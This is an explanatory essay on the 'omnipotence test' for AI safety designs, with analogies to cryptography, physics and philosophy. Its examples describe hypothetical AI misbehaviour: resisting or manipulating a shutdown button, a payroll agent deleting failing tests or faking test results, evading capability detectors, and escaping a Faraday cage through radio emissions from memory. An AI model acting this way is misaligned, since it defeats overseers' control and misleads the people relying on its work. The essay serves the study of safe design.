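# The omnipotence test for AI designs: a question about design, not a prediction of godlike AI

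## What the omnipotence test asks

The omnipotence test, or Omni Test, is a way to check the design of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome, then works out what it would do. If it would do serious harm, the designer treats that as a bug and changes the design, even if nobody expects an AI to have such powers. The test belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want.

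In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the test as a question to programmers. If your AI would hurt you once it knew enough and could do enough, why did you write that program and not a different one? The article appeared on the website Arbital and was last edited on 1 April 2016. Arbital ended in 2017, and in February 2025 LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place, moved the site's public pages into its own wiki.

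*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent as anything that acts in an environment, such as a person, a dog or a program that buys and sells. The omnipotence test concerns agents that also have preferences and choose an action because they forecast that it will lead to a result they prefer. Arbital calls this *Consequentialist cognition*. An option is a course of action open to the agent, and an outcome is the state of the world that follows if the agent takes it.

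Chess shows that very different options can lead to the same kind of outcome. When somebody asks an AI to beat a person at the game, its options on the board are the legal moves. It has many more in the room, and LessWrong's *real is rich* lists several: bribing the opponent with candy, drugging or shooting the opponent, switching the pieces while nobody is looking, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Each could end in something that counts as a win.

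Most people who play against a chess program rely on a capability bound, which is a claim that a system does not know something, cannot do something or cannot do it fast enough. Yudkowsky (2015) observed in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out into the room. That bound is sound for a chess program. The omnipotence test concerns systems for which such a bound might fail, and safety arguments that depend on it.

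### The four parts of the question

The omnipotence test leaves the AI's program exactly as it is. It doesn't give the AI new goals or make it wicked, and the code still ranks outcomes and chooses among options as it did before. Only the facts and options available to the code change, so we can learn something about the design from the answer.

In the test, the imagined AI also knows every fact, including those its designers were counting on it not to know, such as a password or the weak point in a lock. Any safety argument that depends on the AI never finding something out therefore fails.

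Yudkowsky then supposes that the AI can pick any possible outcome and have it at once, without building tools or overcoming opponents. The designer therefore can't argue that the AI could never bring about a particular outcome, or that people would notice in time.

The test has three possible verdicts. The program may be harmless, because it keeps doing what its makers want or at least causes no catastrophe. It may be harmful. Or it may fail safely, meaning it stops, pauses or asks a human when something unforeseen happens. Yudkowsky counts a safe failure as a pass, which makes the test much less demanding than its name suggests. He grants that perhaps no design could use unlimited power well, or even safely, but a program can still pass by noticing that something very strange has happened and suspending itself to disk (saving its state and stopping).

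Suppose two programs play the earlier chess game. The first picks whichever option makes a win most certain. It plays good chess when legal moves are its only options. If it could choose any outcome, nothing in its code would rank a win on the board above a win against a dead opponent, so the verdict is "harmful". The second program considers only legal moves and halts if it finds that it can do anything else, so it fails safely. In ordinary games the two might make the same moves, and in that case an observer could not tell them apart by watching them play.

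Yudkowsky intends the test for future advanced agents that would act in the real world with all its complications, not for every piece of software. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* deliberately defines "advanced" loosely, but gives as examples an AI that can learn subjects it wasn't programmed with, understand people well enough to manipulate them, or devise strategies its makers did not foresee. By the same account, the machine learning systems of the time were nowhere near trying to resist being switched off.

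In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) named a related idea, robustness to scaling up. A design has this property if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to cause harm. One way to check is to imagine that the AI has fully maximised whatever it is optimising for. Garrabrant draws a milder conclusion, that builders may have to rely on designs that lack this robustness but should at least realise that they are doing so. He also distinguishes the case in which one part of a system outgrows another, which readers debated in the comments under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*.

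### A bug that may never strike

Yudkowsky uses an invented case to explain why it matters what a program would do in a situation that may never arise. NASA finds that a certain alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Nobody expects such an alignment for a hundred years. The engineers still don't launch. They conclude that the program has a major bug, since a correct program would not blow up the rocket under any arrangement of the planets.

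A remote case is useful because it can expose a general fault. Programmers seldom write separate code for one alignment of planets. If that alignment crashes the program, some general rule in it is wrong, and the same rule may apply in circumstances that nobody has tried, some of which could arise next week.

LessWrong's *AI safety mindset* gives a longer version with seven planets and a space probe, as well as a real-life example. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that crashes the system as a security flaw, however unusual the trigger. A crash proves that the code can exceed the limits they set for it, and an attacker may find another way to exploit the same bug.

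Meeting such a strict standard takes a lot of effort, which most software doesn't justify. The makers of a word processor can reasonably wait until a customer complains. The standard suits work in which failure is catastrophic and the first attempt has to succeed, such as building a space probe or the control rods of a reactor. The argument depends on advanced AI being work of that kind. Even in such work, systems built to this standard sometimes fail.

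NASA's engineers can fix the code without believing that the planets are about to line up, though people dispute whether the AI version is equally free of prediction. A more immediate limit of the analogy is that an engineer who finds the planetary bug has a fair idea of what correct code would look like, while an AI designer may not, depending on the case. Yudkowsky gives two cases.

### The pause button and the list of approved plans

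An AI's abilities might jump, for example because somebody adds computing power or because a restriction on it breaks. The obvious precaution is to have programmers watch the AI and to give them a pause button. For this to work, the gain must show on the programmers' screens, and one of them must notice it, find it alarming and press the button. The AI must then halt before it has done anything serious with its new abilities.

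Each of those steps takes time, so the plan is safe only if the AI never gains capabilities faster than people can react. That condition is a capability bound. Under the omnipotence supposition, the gain is instant, and the AI can act on it before anyone presses the button.

Yudkowsky would build the pause into the AI. The system checks for unvetted capability gains, meaning new knowledge, skills or access that its overseers have not yet checked and approved. When it detects one, it stops until a programmer approves the use of the new ability. Programmers do not have to act faster than the AI, so the rule works the same way whether a gain takes a month or a microsecond. It also covers omnipotence, which is one more gain that no programmer has approved.

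He would want this design even from a team that had never seen its system improve sharply within a day, because people cannot be extremely confident about the limits of an agent much more capable than they are. Arbital compares this to people in the tenth century trying to set a ceiling on twentieth-century technology, who could have reasoned with great care and still missed radio.

The self-pausing design no longer needs the premise about speed, but it has premises of its own. Someone has to write a detector that recognises a new ability when it appears, and the AI must not try to evade the detector.

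Yudkowsky's other example concerns the plans an AI may use to carry out a task. Programmers could blacklist the features that make a plan bad and let the AI use any plan that has none of them. Or they could use a whitelist, which limits the AI to the kinds of plan its users have approved, and have it generalise from the approved cases as narrowly as it sensibly can. He calls the second approach conservative planning.

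Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains narrow generalisation with a number puzzle. A learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a set and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which are not much like the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and includes only nine numbers, while "primes from 3 to 19" includes seven. The narrowest rule includes only the four numbers given, so it is useless to a learner facing a new case.

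Suppose an AI is asked for a burrito that is safe to eat. Programmers who work by exclusion have to show it burritos containing botulinum toxin, ricin, radioactive iodine and so on, and mark each one wrong, without ever finding out whether they have covered everything. A conservative planner buys ingredients from a shop and cooks them, because the approved burritos were made that way. If an unusual method looks better on other grounds (Arbital's example is a nanomachine that assembles the burrito with fewer side effects), the planner can ask the user about that step before doing anything.

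Suppose that either AI suddenly acquires every possible option. The blacklist covers only what the programmers thought of, so it leaves almost all of the new options open, including the terrible ones. The whitelist keeps the new options closed until the users approve them. Arbital gives a small example of the same thing from a computer game. An AI watches human players run on the ground, then has to plan how an object should move a box across a room. It can also fly. If it plans conservatively, the box still travels along the ground.

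Even so, a whitelist is not automatically safe. A powerful search for the best plan among the approved kinds may find a dangerous plan that happens to qualify. If safety depends on the whitelist, according to Arbital, the whitelist must have no loopholes. Referring unusual steps to the user helps only to the extent that the user can judge them. A whitelisting design passes the omnipotence test if people could accept every plan the list allows, which is hard to establish.

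### The two lines of defence

Both examples rest on a view about what an AI should be looking for. A planning agent searches through possible actions. If the search covers ways to do harm or get past a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers that a bug, even if everyone is confident that the search will find nothing. His reason is that the programmers decide what the machine computes, and in this case they have programmed it to look for ways to hurt them.

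The first line of defence is therefore an AI designed not to seek harm. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky advises designers to begin by thinking as though there were no outside barriers, so that the barriers do not distract them. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to build such an AI, using Internet access as the example. A directed AI can have the whole Internet because it wants to do good there and understands well enough what would be good. A limited AI that unexpectedly gets online does not use the connection, because nobody has approved that domain yet. Either design satisfies the omnipotence test, which here means planning as though the AI will simply get Internet access "on some random Tuesday".

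Nobody has a general recipe for either. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which includes the test as a special case, gives the example of a shutdown button on an AI that fetches coffee, where each fix leads to another problem. The AI cannot fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. If its designers reward it for the button's existence, it has a reason to keep the button but prevent anyone from pressing it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever humans want that, it has a reason to change what humans want. If they make it want to switch off after the button is pressed, it may first build a second agent to finish the job. Arbital calls how to implement the principle a major open problem, so a design can fail the test even when nobody has a better one.

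The second line of defence is a set of barriers outside the AI, in case the design is flawed. Yudkowsky's example is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The designers first build an AI that does not want any communication channel its overseers have not approved. Then they put its hardware in the cage anyway and make sure there are no mobile phone towers nearby. The towers matter because a computer's memory gives off radio waves as it works, and a program that controlled the pattern of its memory use might be able to imitate a phone signal.

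Limits on an AI's capabilities are a legitimate consideration when designing barriers to contain it. No barrier could hold an omnipotent agent, so it would make no sense to judge barriers by the omnipotence test. Designers have to fit them to the powers they think the AI will realistically have, and assume that it cannot break the laws of physics as people understand them. Yudkowsky calls the attempt to estimate those powers a reasonable project, but he objects to relying mainly on the estimate. Designers should assume that every barrier will fail when they work on the AI, and that the AI's design has failed when they work on the barriers. Arbital compares this to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts, even though no plan for running the station includes a meltdown.

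## Why supposing unlimited power is not predicting it

While designing the AI, a team that follows this advice supposes that the AI is omnipotent, but while designing the Faraday cage, the team supposes that the AI has realistic powers. The team can suppose both, even though nobody could believe both, because a supposition only has to help with the task it is used for.

The omnipotence test is a heuristic for finding flaws in an AI design. It makes no claim about how capable the system will become, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction that AI systems will, or probably will, become all-knowing and all-powerful.

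Whether an omnipotent AI will ever exist is a separate question from whether imagining one is useful. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the forecast of an omnipotent AI would be false, but imagining one might still expose flaws in systems that companies already run. Even if an omnipotent AI were certain to arrive, the exercise might be useless, perhaps because nobody could work out what such an AI would do.

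The forecast and the heuristic also need different evidence. To assess the forecast, we would look at how fast AI capabilities are growing and at what physics and mathematics allow. A proof that no machine can know everything would refute it. To assess the heuristic, we would want a track record. Reviewers could apply the test to fifty designs, and engineers could then run all fifty under ordinary conditions in a sealed environment. If the designs that failed the test caused more trouble than the others, that would support the heuristic. If they didn't, or if the reviewers couldn't agree on their verdicts, that would count against it, whatever the laws of physics allow.

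The heuristic reading depends on one modest claim from Yudkowsky, that people cannot be extremely confident about an advanced agent's limits. If engineers could be certain of those limits, they would gain little by checking what happens beyond them. The claim is about what people can know, so it could be true of an AI whose actual powers are quite ordinary.

Someone who puts the chance of an omnipotent AI at zero can still have good reason to worry about a design that relies on capability bounds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a design relies on twenty bounds, each with a 1% chance of failing, and that harm follows if any one fails. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰, and omnipotence would take far more than that. If the bounds tend to fail together, the chance of at least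 one failure drops, but never below 1%.

### How readers mix them up

In July 2020 a contributor to LessWrong published a classification of alignment research. It defined superintelligent AI as AI that is much smarter and faster than humans and "almost passes the omnipotence test". One reader understood the test to be about whether an AI would stay aligned however much its knowledge and capabilities grew, and was puzzled to see it in a definition of superintelligence, which is usually just about capabilities. The contributor replied that they had meant an almost omnipotent AI, aligned or not, and changed the wording.

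The slip changed which systems counted as superintelligent. Under the original wording, an AI able and inclined to wipe out humanity would not have qualified, because it would fail the omnipotence test. A pocket calculator would have met that part of the definition, since it would keep adding numbers however much knowledge it was given.

A related difficulty came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. One reader doubted that it was important to design for a case in which one part of an AI system becomes omniscient while the others do not, because he did not expect large gaps in power to open up unnoticed. A reply asked what mechanism would keep the AI safe in that case, and someone then pointed out that he seemed to have called the case unlikely rather than safe. The first reader had also made a stronger point, that if people can say fairly precisely how large a gap a design can tolerate,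 its failure at some larger gap is not a very compelling concern. Cryptographers would recognise this objection to the heuristic reading.

Yudkowsky's wording partly explains the confusion. He begins by supposing that "your AI suddenly became omniscient and omnipotent", and the word "suddenly" makes this sound like an event that somebody expects. He then writes that an advanced AI "should be expected to remain aligned" in those circumstances, which a hasty reader could take to mean that he expects the AI to gain such powers. In his pause-button example, an AI gains abilities faster than programmers can react, which some people in the field consider a real possibility. He has also argued for years that AI will far surpass human abilities, so readers who know that work may assume he is repeating that argument here.

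Other sentences in the article also rule out reading it as a forecast. The omnipotence always comes after "suppose", "if" or "even if". Yudkowsky puts quotation marks around "unreasonable" when describing the conditions a design should withstand, and he calls the test a policy proposal, which is something to adopt or reject, not a claim about what will happen. The rocket example would make little sense in a forecast, because nobody in it expects the planets to align for another century. The advice about barriers is the clearest evidence, since someone who expected an omnipotent AI would have no reason to recommend a Faraday cage.

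### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky doesn't number the steps of his argument, but a reconstruction might go like this:

1. Designers who claim that an AI system is safe need an argument for the claim, and the argument rests on premises.
2. Some of the premises are capability bounds, such as "the AI does not know the password". Others describe what the program does, such as "it considers only approved plans".
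3. The omnipotence supposition removes every capability bound at once and leaves the program as it is.
4. If the argument still shows that the system does no harm or fails safely, it did not depend on a capability bound.
5. If the argument no longer shows this, it depended on at least one capability bound, or on several together.
6. People can seldom be extremely confident about the limits of an advanced agent.
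7. Designers should therefore treat the dependence as a bug and look for a design without it.

None of these steps is a prediction that an AI will be omnipotent. A critic can accept the first five, which are matters of logic, and still reject the conclusion. The critic might think that people know the limits of a particular system very well, or that the risk doesn't justify what it would take to remove the dependence.

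The phrase "several together" in step 5 matters because a design can have backups. A load-bearing premise is an assumption whose failure would make the safety argument fail. If a door has two good locks, a burglar who picks one is still stopped by the other. So the assumption that he can't pick a particular lock isn't load-bearing alone, but the assumptions about both locks are load-bearing together. Imagining a burglar who can open anything shows that the house depends on its locks, but not whether it has one lock or two.

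To find out which limits on the AI's power a design's safety depends on, designers have to restore the limits and then remove them one at a time, in pairs and so on. With ten limits, there are 1,023 ways to remove one or more. A safety argument that relies on none of the ten covers all of those cases, so it makes sense to start by removing all ten.

### A software agent under three designs

Suppose a company has an AI agent fix bugs in its payroll program. The agent has access to the repository, a shared store that holds the program's code and a record of every change. The repository also contains automated tests, which run the program on sample cases and report wrong answers. The agent's goal is to make every test pass, but the company wants people to receive the right pay.

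The company considers three designs:

- **The watched agent** looks for any way to make the tests pass. It doesn't know the administrator's password, which would let it delete a test. If anyone deletes a test, an alarm sounds, and an engineer restores the test before the company uses the new version. A reviewer also reads every change that the agent proposes.
- **The blacklisted agent** works under the same arrangements, but its code rejects any plan that involves the administrator's account.
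- **The whitelisted agent** considers only kinds of edit that the company has approved. It also pauses if it detects an unvetted capability gain.

The table gives the result of removing different capability bounds.

| Bound removed | Watched agent | Blacklisted agent | Whitelisted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug |
| Password: it does not know the administrator's password | Deletes the failing test, which the engineer restores | Rejects that plan and fixes the bug | Pauses |
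| Speed: it cannot finish before the engineer responds | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug | Pauses |
| Password and speed | Deletes the failing test, and wrong pay goes out | Rejects that plan and fixes the bug | Pauses |
| Review: it cannot write a bad change that the reviewer would miss | May fake the test results, and wrong pay goes out | May fake the test results, and wrong pay goes out | Pauses if it detects the new skill; otherwise makes only approved kinds of edit |
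| Every capability bound | Harmful | Harmful | Fails safely, if its detector works |

The watched agent causes no lasting harm if only the password bound or only the speed bound fails, because each backs up the other. If both fail, people get the wrong pay. The review bound has no backup. An agent that only has to make the tests pass could write code that recognises the sample cases and returns the expected answers but still miscalculates everybody's real pay, and only the reviewer could stop it.

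The blacklist fails in the last row because an agent that knows everything knows the passwords of other employees who can delete tests, and the blacklist doesn't cover their accounts.

The whitelisted agent does best, although a lot depends on its detector. A new talent for misleading reviewers would be much harder to detect than a new password, which a detector could easily find. If the detector missed the talent, safety would depend entirely on whether any approved kind of edit could do harm.

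The password bound might fail without any increase in the agent's intelligence. For example, a tired engineer could save the administrator's password in a file in the repository, and the agent could read it.

### The enemy with unlimited time

Cryptographers used similar reasoning long before computers existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist working in France, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and its users can change it whenever they like. This meant that a cipher's security could not depend on the enemy's ignorance of the system. Kerckhoffs could set this requirement without predicting that the enemy would capture every codebook.

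Claude Shannon, the mathematician who later founded information theory, removed a different limit in a 1945 memorandum, where he considered whether an enemy could solve a cipher "given unlimited time". When he published his theory of secrecy systems in 1949, he also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called that assumption pessimistic and hence safe, but realistic in the long run, because an enemy usually finds out eventually. A supposition can therefore be both a useful heuristic and a reasonable forecast, but for different reasons.

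Shannon showed that some ciphers withstand an enemy with unlimited computing power. They have what he called perfect secrecy, which means that seeing the encrypted message does not change the enemy's estimate of the original. In symbols, P(M | C) = P(M) for every message M and every encrypted message C.

In the simplest example, a general will send his officer either 1 for "attack" or 0 for "retreat", and the enemy thinks there is a 70% chance of an attack. Beforehand, the general and the officer secretly toss a coin. If it lands heads, the general will send the digit unchanged, and if it lands tails, he will swap it for the other one. The enemy intercepts a 1. It could mean "attack" with heads, which had a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or "retreat" with tails, which had a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The chance of an attack is therefore 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.15) = 70%, the same as before.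 A faster computer would not help the enemy, because the intercepted digit gives no information about which order the general sent.

A longer message needs a coin toss for every digit. This method, called the one-time pad, is safe however much computing power the enemy has, provided the tosses are random, secret and never reused. If the general encrypts two messages with the same tosses, the enemy can compare the encrypted messages and see at which positions the originals differ.

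Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so in practice somebody who wants to send a gigabyte must first deliver a gigabyte of key in secret. Most people instead use ciphers that a sufficiently powerful computer could break. A common kind has a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers have looked hard for one for decades.

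Cryptographers routinely accept designs whose security depends on a limit to an attacker's capabilities, provided they can state the limit and leave an enormous margin. This supports the idea that a precise limit could be good enough. It also fits Garrabrant's view that builders may rely on a system's limits if they realise they are doing so. But while cryptographers can count the possible keys, nobody can yet make a similar count of what an AI would need to mislead a reviewer.

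The most serious difference between ciphers and AI designs is that a cipher designer can't change the enemy's wish to read the message, only make reading it harder, while an AI's designers have some choice about what it tries to do. Shannon's enemy has unlimited time but does not know the key. An omniscient enemy would know both the key and the message, so no cipher could keep anything from him. An AI design might still pass a test this strict, because its designers can look for one that would not misuse unlimited power even if it had it.

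However, designers only partly choose an AI's goals. Yudkowsky's question of why the programmers wrote that program and not another fits an AI whose goals somebody wrote down. Developers mostly train today's large AI models instead, adjusting billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They choose the training, but they can't simply look up what goals the system has learned. The less they know about those goals, the more their position resembles the cipher designer's, and the harder it is to say whether the system passes the omnipotence test.

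### Frictionless planes and Maxwell's demon

Physicists also suppose things they know to be false. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo considered perfectly round balls rolling down perfectly hard, smooth planes with nothing to slow them. He did not expect anyone to make such a plane. Ignoring friction let him see how a slope affects speed.

This works because real slopes behave more like the ideal one as they get smoother. A block sliding down a slope of 30 degrees accelerates at g(sin 30° − μ cos 30°), where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ measures the friction. If μ is 0.1, the acceleration is about 4.1. If μ is 0.01, it is about 4.8, and with no friction it is 4.9. An engineer who knows the frictionless answer knows roughly what happens on a very slippery slope, and can work out how large the error might be.

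No formula describes how an AI's behaviour changes with its capability, and the change need not be smooth. An AI doctor that sincerely wants its patients to recover would always prescribe the right drug if it knew everything, so it might well pass the omnipotence test. With half the knowledge and the same confidence, it could kill people. The doctor is safe only if it knows enough, which designers ought to question but the test assumes by supposing omniscience. The test is therefore good at exposing safety arguments that rely on an AI being too weak to do harm, but it can hide arguments that rely on the AI being competent. A designer who wants to catch both has to check lower levels of capability as well.

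Maxwell's demon is a closer comparison, because it also involves a being with unusual powers. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described it in a letter in 1867 and in his *Theory of Heat* in 1871. A wall with a small hole divides a box of air in two. A tiny being who can see every molecule opens and closes the hole so that fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One side gets hotter and the other colder without any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

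Maxwell imagined his demon to show that the second law, as he understood it, is a statistical truth about huge numbers of molecules, and that it holds for people because they cannot handle molecules one at a time. He was not predicting that such a being would exist. In the terms of the omnipotence test, he had found that a law of nature depends on a capability bound. To make this point, he only had to suppose a being with sharper senses than ours that is otherwise as finite as we are.

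Physicists later argued that Maxwell's demon would not break the second law of thermodynamics. In 1982 Charles Bennett, building on work by Rolf Landauer, argued that the demon must eventually erase its records of the molecules, and that erasing them gives off enough heat to offset the sorting. Maxwell had imagined a mind that could work without producing this heat. His thought experiment was still valuable, because physicists learned a good deal about the connection between information and heat by working out exactly why the demon fails. But they could use well-tested equations to decide which parts of the story to keep. Someone who imagines an omnipotent AI has, at best, the program's code, and much less guidance about everything else.

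### Can an impossible supposition teach anything?

Supposing omnipotence may be more problematic than supposing the demon. Some proofs suggest that no agent inside the world could know everything about it. If so, the omnipotence test supposes something impossible under any circumstances. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a sentence about what would happen if something impossible were true. On the standard theory, every counterpossible is true, whatever outcome it describes.

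The theory comes from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On their account, the sentence "If it had rained, they would have cancelled the match" is true if they cancel the match in the possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) that are most like ours except that it rained. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no worlds to consider, so nothing can make the sentence false. It counts as true in the same way that "every unicorn in this room is asleep" counts as true because there are no unicorns in the room.

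French (2024), in *Reflection*, gives the examples "If Sally were to square the circle, we would be surprised" and "If Sally were to square the circle, we would not be surprised." Squaring a circle means constructing a square of the same area with only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians have known since 1882 to be impossible. The first sentence seems right and the second seems wrong, but on the standard theory both are true.

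If a conditional counted as true whenever its "if" clause was false, then "If this program were omnipotent, it would harm people" and "If this program were omnipotent, it would harm nobody" would both be true of every program, since none is omnipotent. Every design would then both pass and fail the omnipotence test.

Some philosophers, the nonvacuists, reply that the standard theory is wrong and that many counterpossibles are false. *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses an example that Timothy Williamson, who defends the standard theory, uses against them. Somebody answers "11" to the question "What is 5 + 7?" but believes he answered "13". A nonvacuist accepts that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum wrong, and denies that he would have got it right. Williamson thinks such examples fail when thought through. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and by subtracting 1 repeatedly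 we would eventually reach 0 = 1. Somebody with no right answers would then have one right answer, so he would also have got the sum right.

Nonvacuists can refuse to do the subtraction. Many of them add impossible worlds to the theory, in which 5 + 7 might be 13 while the rest of arithmetic stays the same. They can then treat one of French's sentences as true and the other as false, and the same approach would rescue the omnipotence test. But somebody has to decide what else stays the same in the impossible world. In the omnipotence test, the program obviously stays the same. It is much less obvious what to keep if the AI knows everything, including what it is about to do.

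Defenders of the test don't have to win this dispute. The standard theory treats a supposition as empty only if it holds in no possible world. On the usual view, some possible worlds have different laws of physics, so a supposition isn't empty just because it breaks ours. "If the AI could send signals faster than light, it would escape" can therefore be true or false in the ordinary way. The objection applies only to the parts of omnipotence that are impossible whatever the laws of physics.

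The better reply is that the numbered argument doesn't need an omnipotent agent. Designers can write out their safety argument, cross out every capability bound, and check whether the conclusion still follows. Crossing out "the agent does not know the password" doesn't assert that the agent knows every fact, so designers can notice a gap in the proof without imagining an impossible world. They can then use the gap to look for possible cases, such as the tired engineer who leaves a password in the repository. This version also deals with the AI doctor case, because the argument may not assume that the agent is either ignorant or omniscient.

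Part of the objection still holds, because some limits on capability are mathematically proven. Suppose that a company gives its AI a file encrypted with a one-time pad and relies on the AI being unable to work out the contents from the encrypted file alone. If we suppose the AI is omnipotent, it knows the contents, so the company has a bug to fix. But if the key is random, secret and never reused, no real AI could recover the contents from the encrypted file, however intelligent it was, so the company would do better to put its effort into guarding the key.

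## What physics allows an arbitrarily capable system

Physics rules out some capabilities as firmly as Shannon's proof rules out breaking a one-time pad. The omnipotence test could therefore be weakened so that the designer supposes an AI that can do anything the laws of physics permit, rather than anything at all. This version mostly avoids the trouble with counterpossibles. It also lets a safety argument rely on a limit to the AI's capabilities, provided that physics guarantees the limit. Whether that helps designers depends on how many useful limits physics guarantees.

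The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do. He called this computer the "ultimate laptop". His figures don't depend on any particular technology because they follow from the speed of light (c), the gravitational constant, Boltzmann's constant (k), which relates temperature to energy, and the reduced Planck constant (ħ), which sets the scale of quantum effects.

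### Energy, speed, memory and distance

Erasing a bit, the step that defeats Maxwell's demon, takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a gigawatt of power allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second. This minimum exists because the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a bit that could have been 0 or 1, the difference between those states must pass into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

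People once thought this limit was much stricter. In the 1950s John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation had to give off kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so, and in 1973 Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation without losing information. A safety argument based on von Neumann's version would therefore have had a false premise.

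Energy also limits speed. According to a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one, so a computer can take at most 2E/πħ steps a second. Lloyd assumed that the ultimate laptop could use all the energy in its mass, which by E = mc² is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. That allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one gets less energy and slows in proportion.

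Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, or about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram in a litre. Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop is only about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could store only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about as much as a few hundred large hard drives.

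Finally, no signal can travel faster than light. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time a typical bit in the ultimate laptop could flip about ten billion times. Its parts would therefore have to do most of their work without exchanging signals.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Its memory would be hotter than 500 million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, which might perform 10⁴⁰ steps a second. If every step erased a bit at room temperature, this computer would give off more than 100 times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, so almost none of its steps could erase a bit.

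The table compares these limits with a human brain and a conventional one-gigawatt data centre. I assume the brain weighs 1.4 kilograms, runs on 20 watts and does 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a common middle estimate.

The data centre contains about 10,000 tonnes of computers, measures a kilometre across and does 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, each counted as 1,000 logic steps. These figures are rough, and some could be wrong by a factor of 100.

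| | Human brain | One-gigawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Logic steps per second | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| Limit if every step erases a bit (Landauer) | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Limit from total energy, including mass (Margolus–Levitin) | 8 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Bits stored | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Limit on bits stored (Bekenstein) | 3 × 10⁴² | 10⁵³ |
| Time for a signal to cross | 1.5 milliseconds | 5 microseconds |
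| Limit on crossing time (speed of light) | 0.5 nanoseconds | 3.3 microseconds |

Most of the gaps are enormous. Lloyd's computer made of ordinary matter could do in one second what would take the data centre 300 million years. The speed of light is the exception, because signals in glass fibre already travel at about two-thirds of it. No amount of intelligence could make them cross the data centre even twice as fast.

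If testing each key of the 128-bit cipher took a million steps, the computer made of ordinary matter would try them all in under ten hours, and the ultimate laptop in under a microsecond. Cryptographers have good reason to trust the cipher, but its safety depends on the limits of what people can build, which are much tighter than the limits of physics.

### Why small uncertainties ruin long forecasts

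An AI with unlimited computing power would still need accurate information to predict the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, considers an AI that has as much cognitive ability as you like but still obeys the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson argue that it could be little better than people at some tasks, either because people already do them almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because they are too hard for anyone to do well, as with some forecasts.

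The argument is based on chaos. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. An uncertainty that starts at δ₀ and grows at a rate λ is about δ₀ × e^(λt) after time t. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore look ahead for about (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only a fixed amount of time to the forecast.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by 5¹², or about 240 million, so an uncertainty the width of an atom has become a couple of centimetres. By then it is impossible to predict which disk the ball will hit. Someone who measured the ball's position to a tenth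 of a millimetre could predict three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely would add only about nine more. AI Impacts explains that even greater precision doesn't help because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

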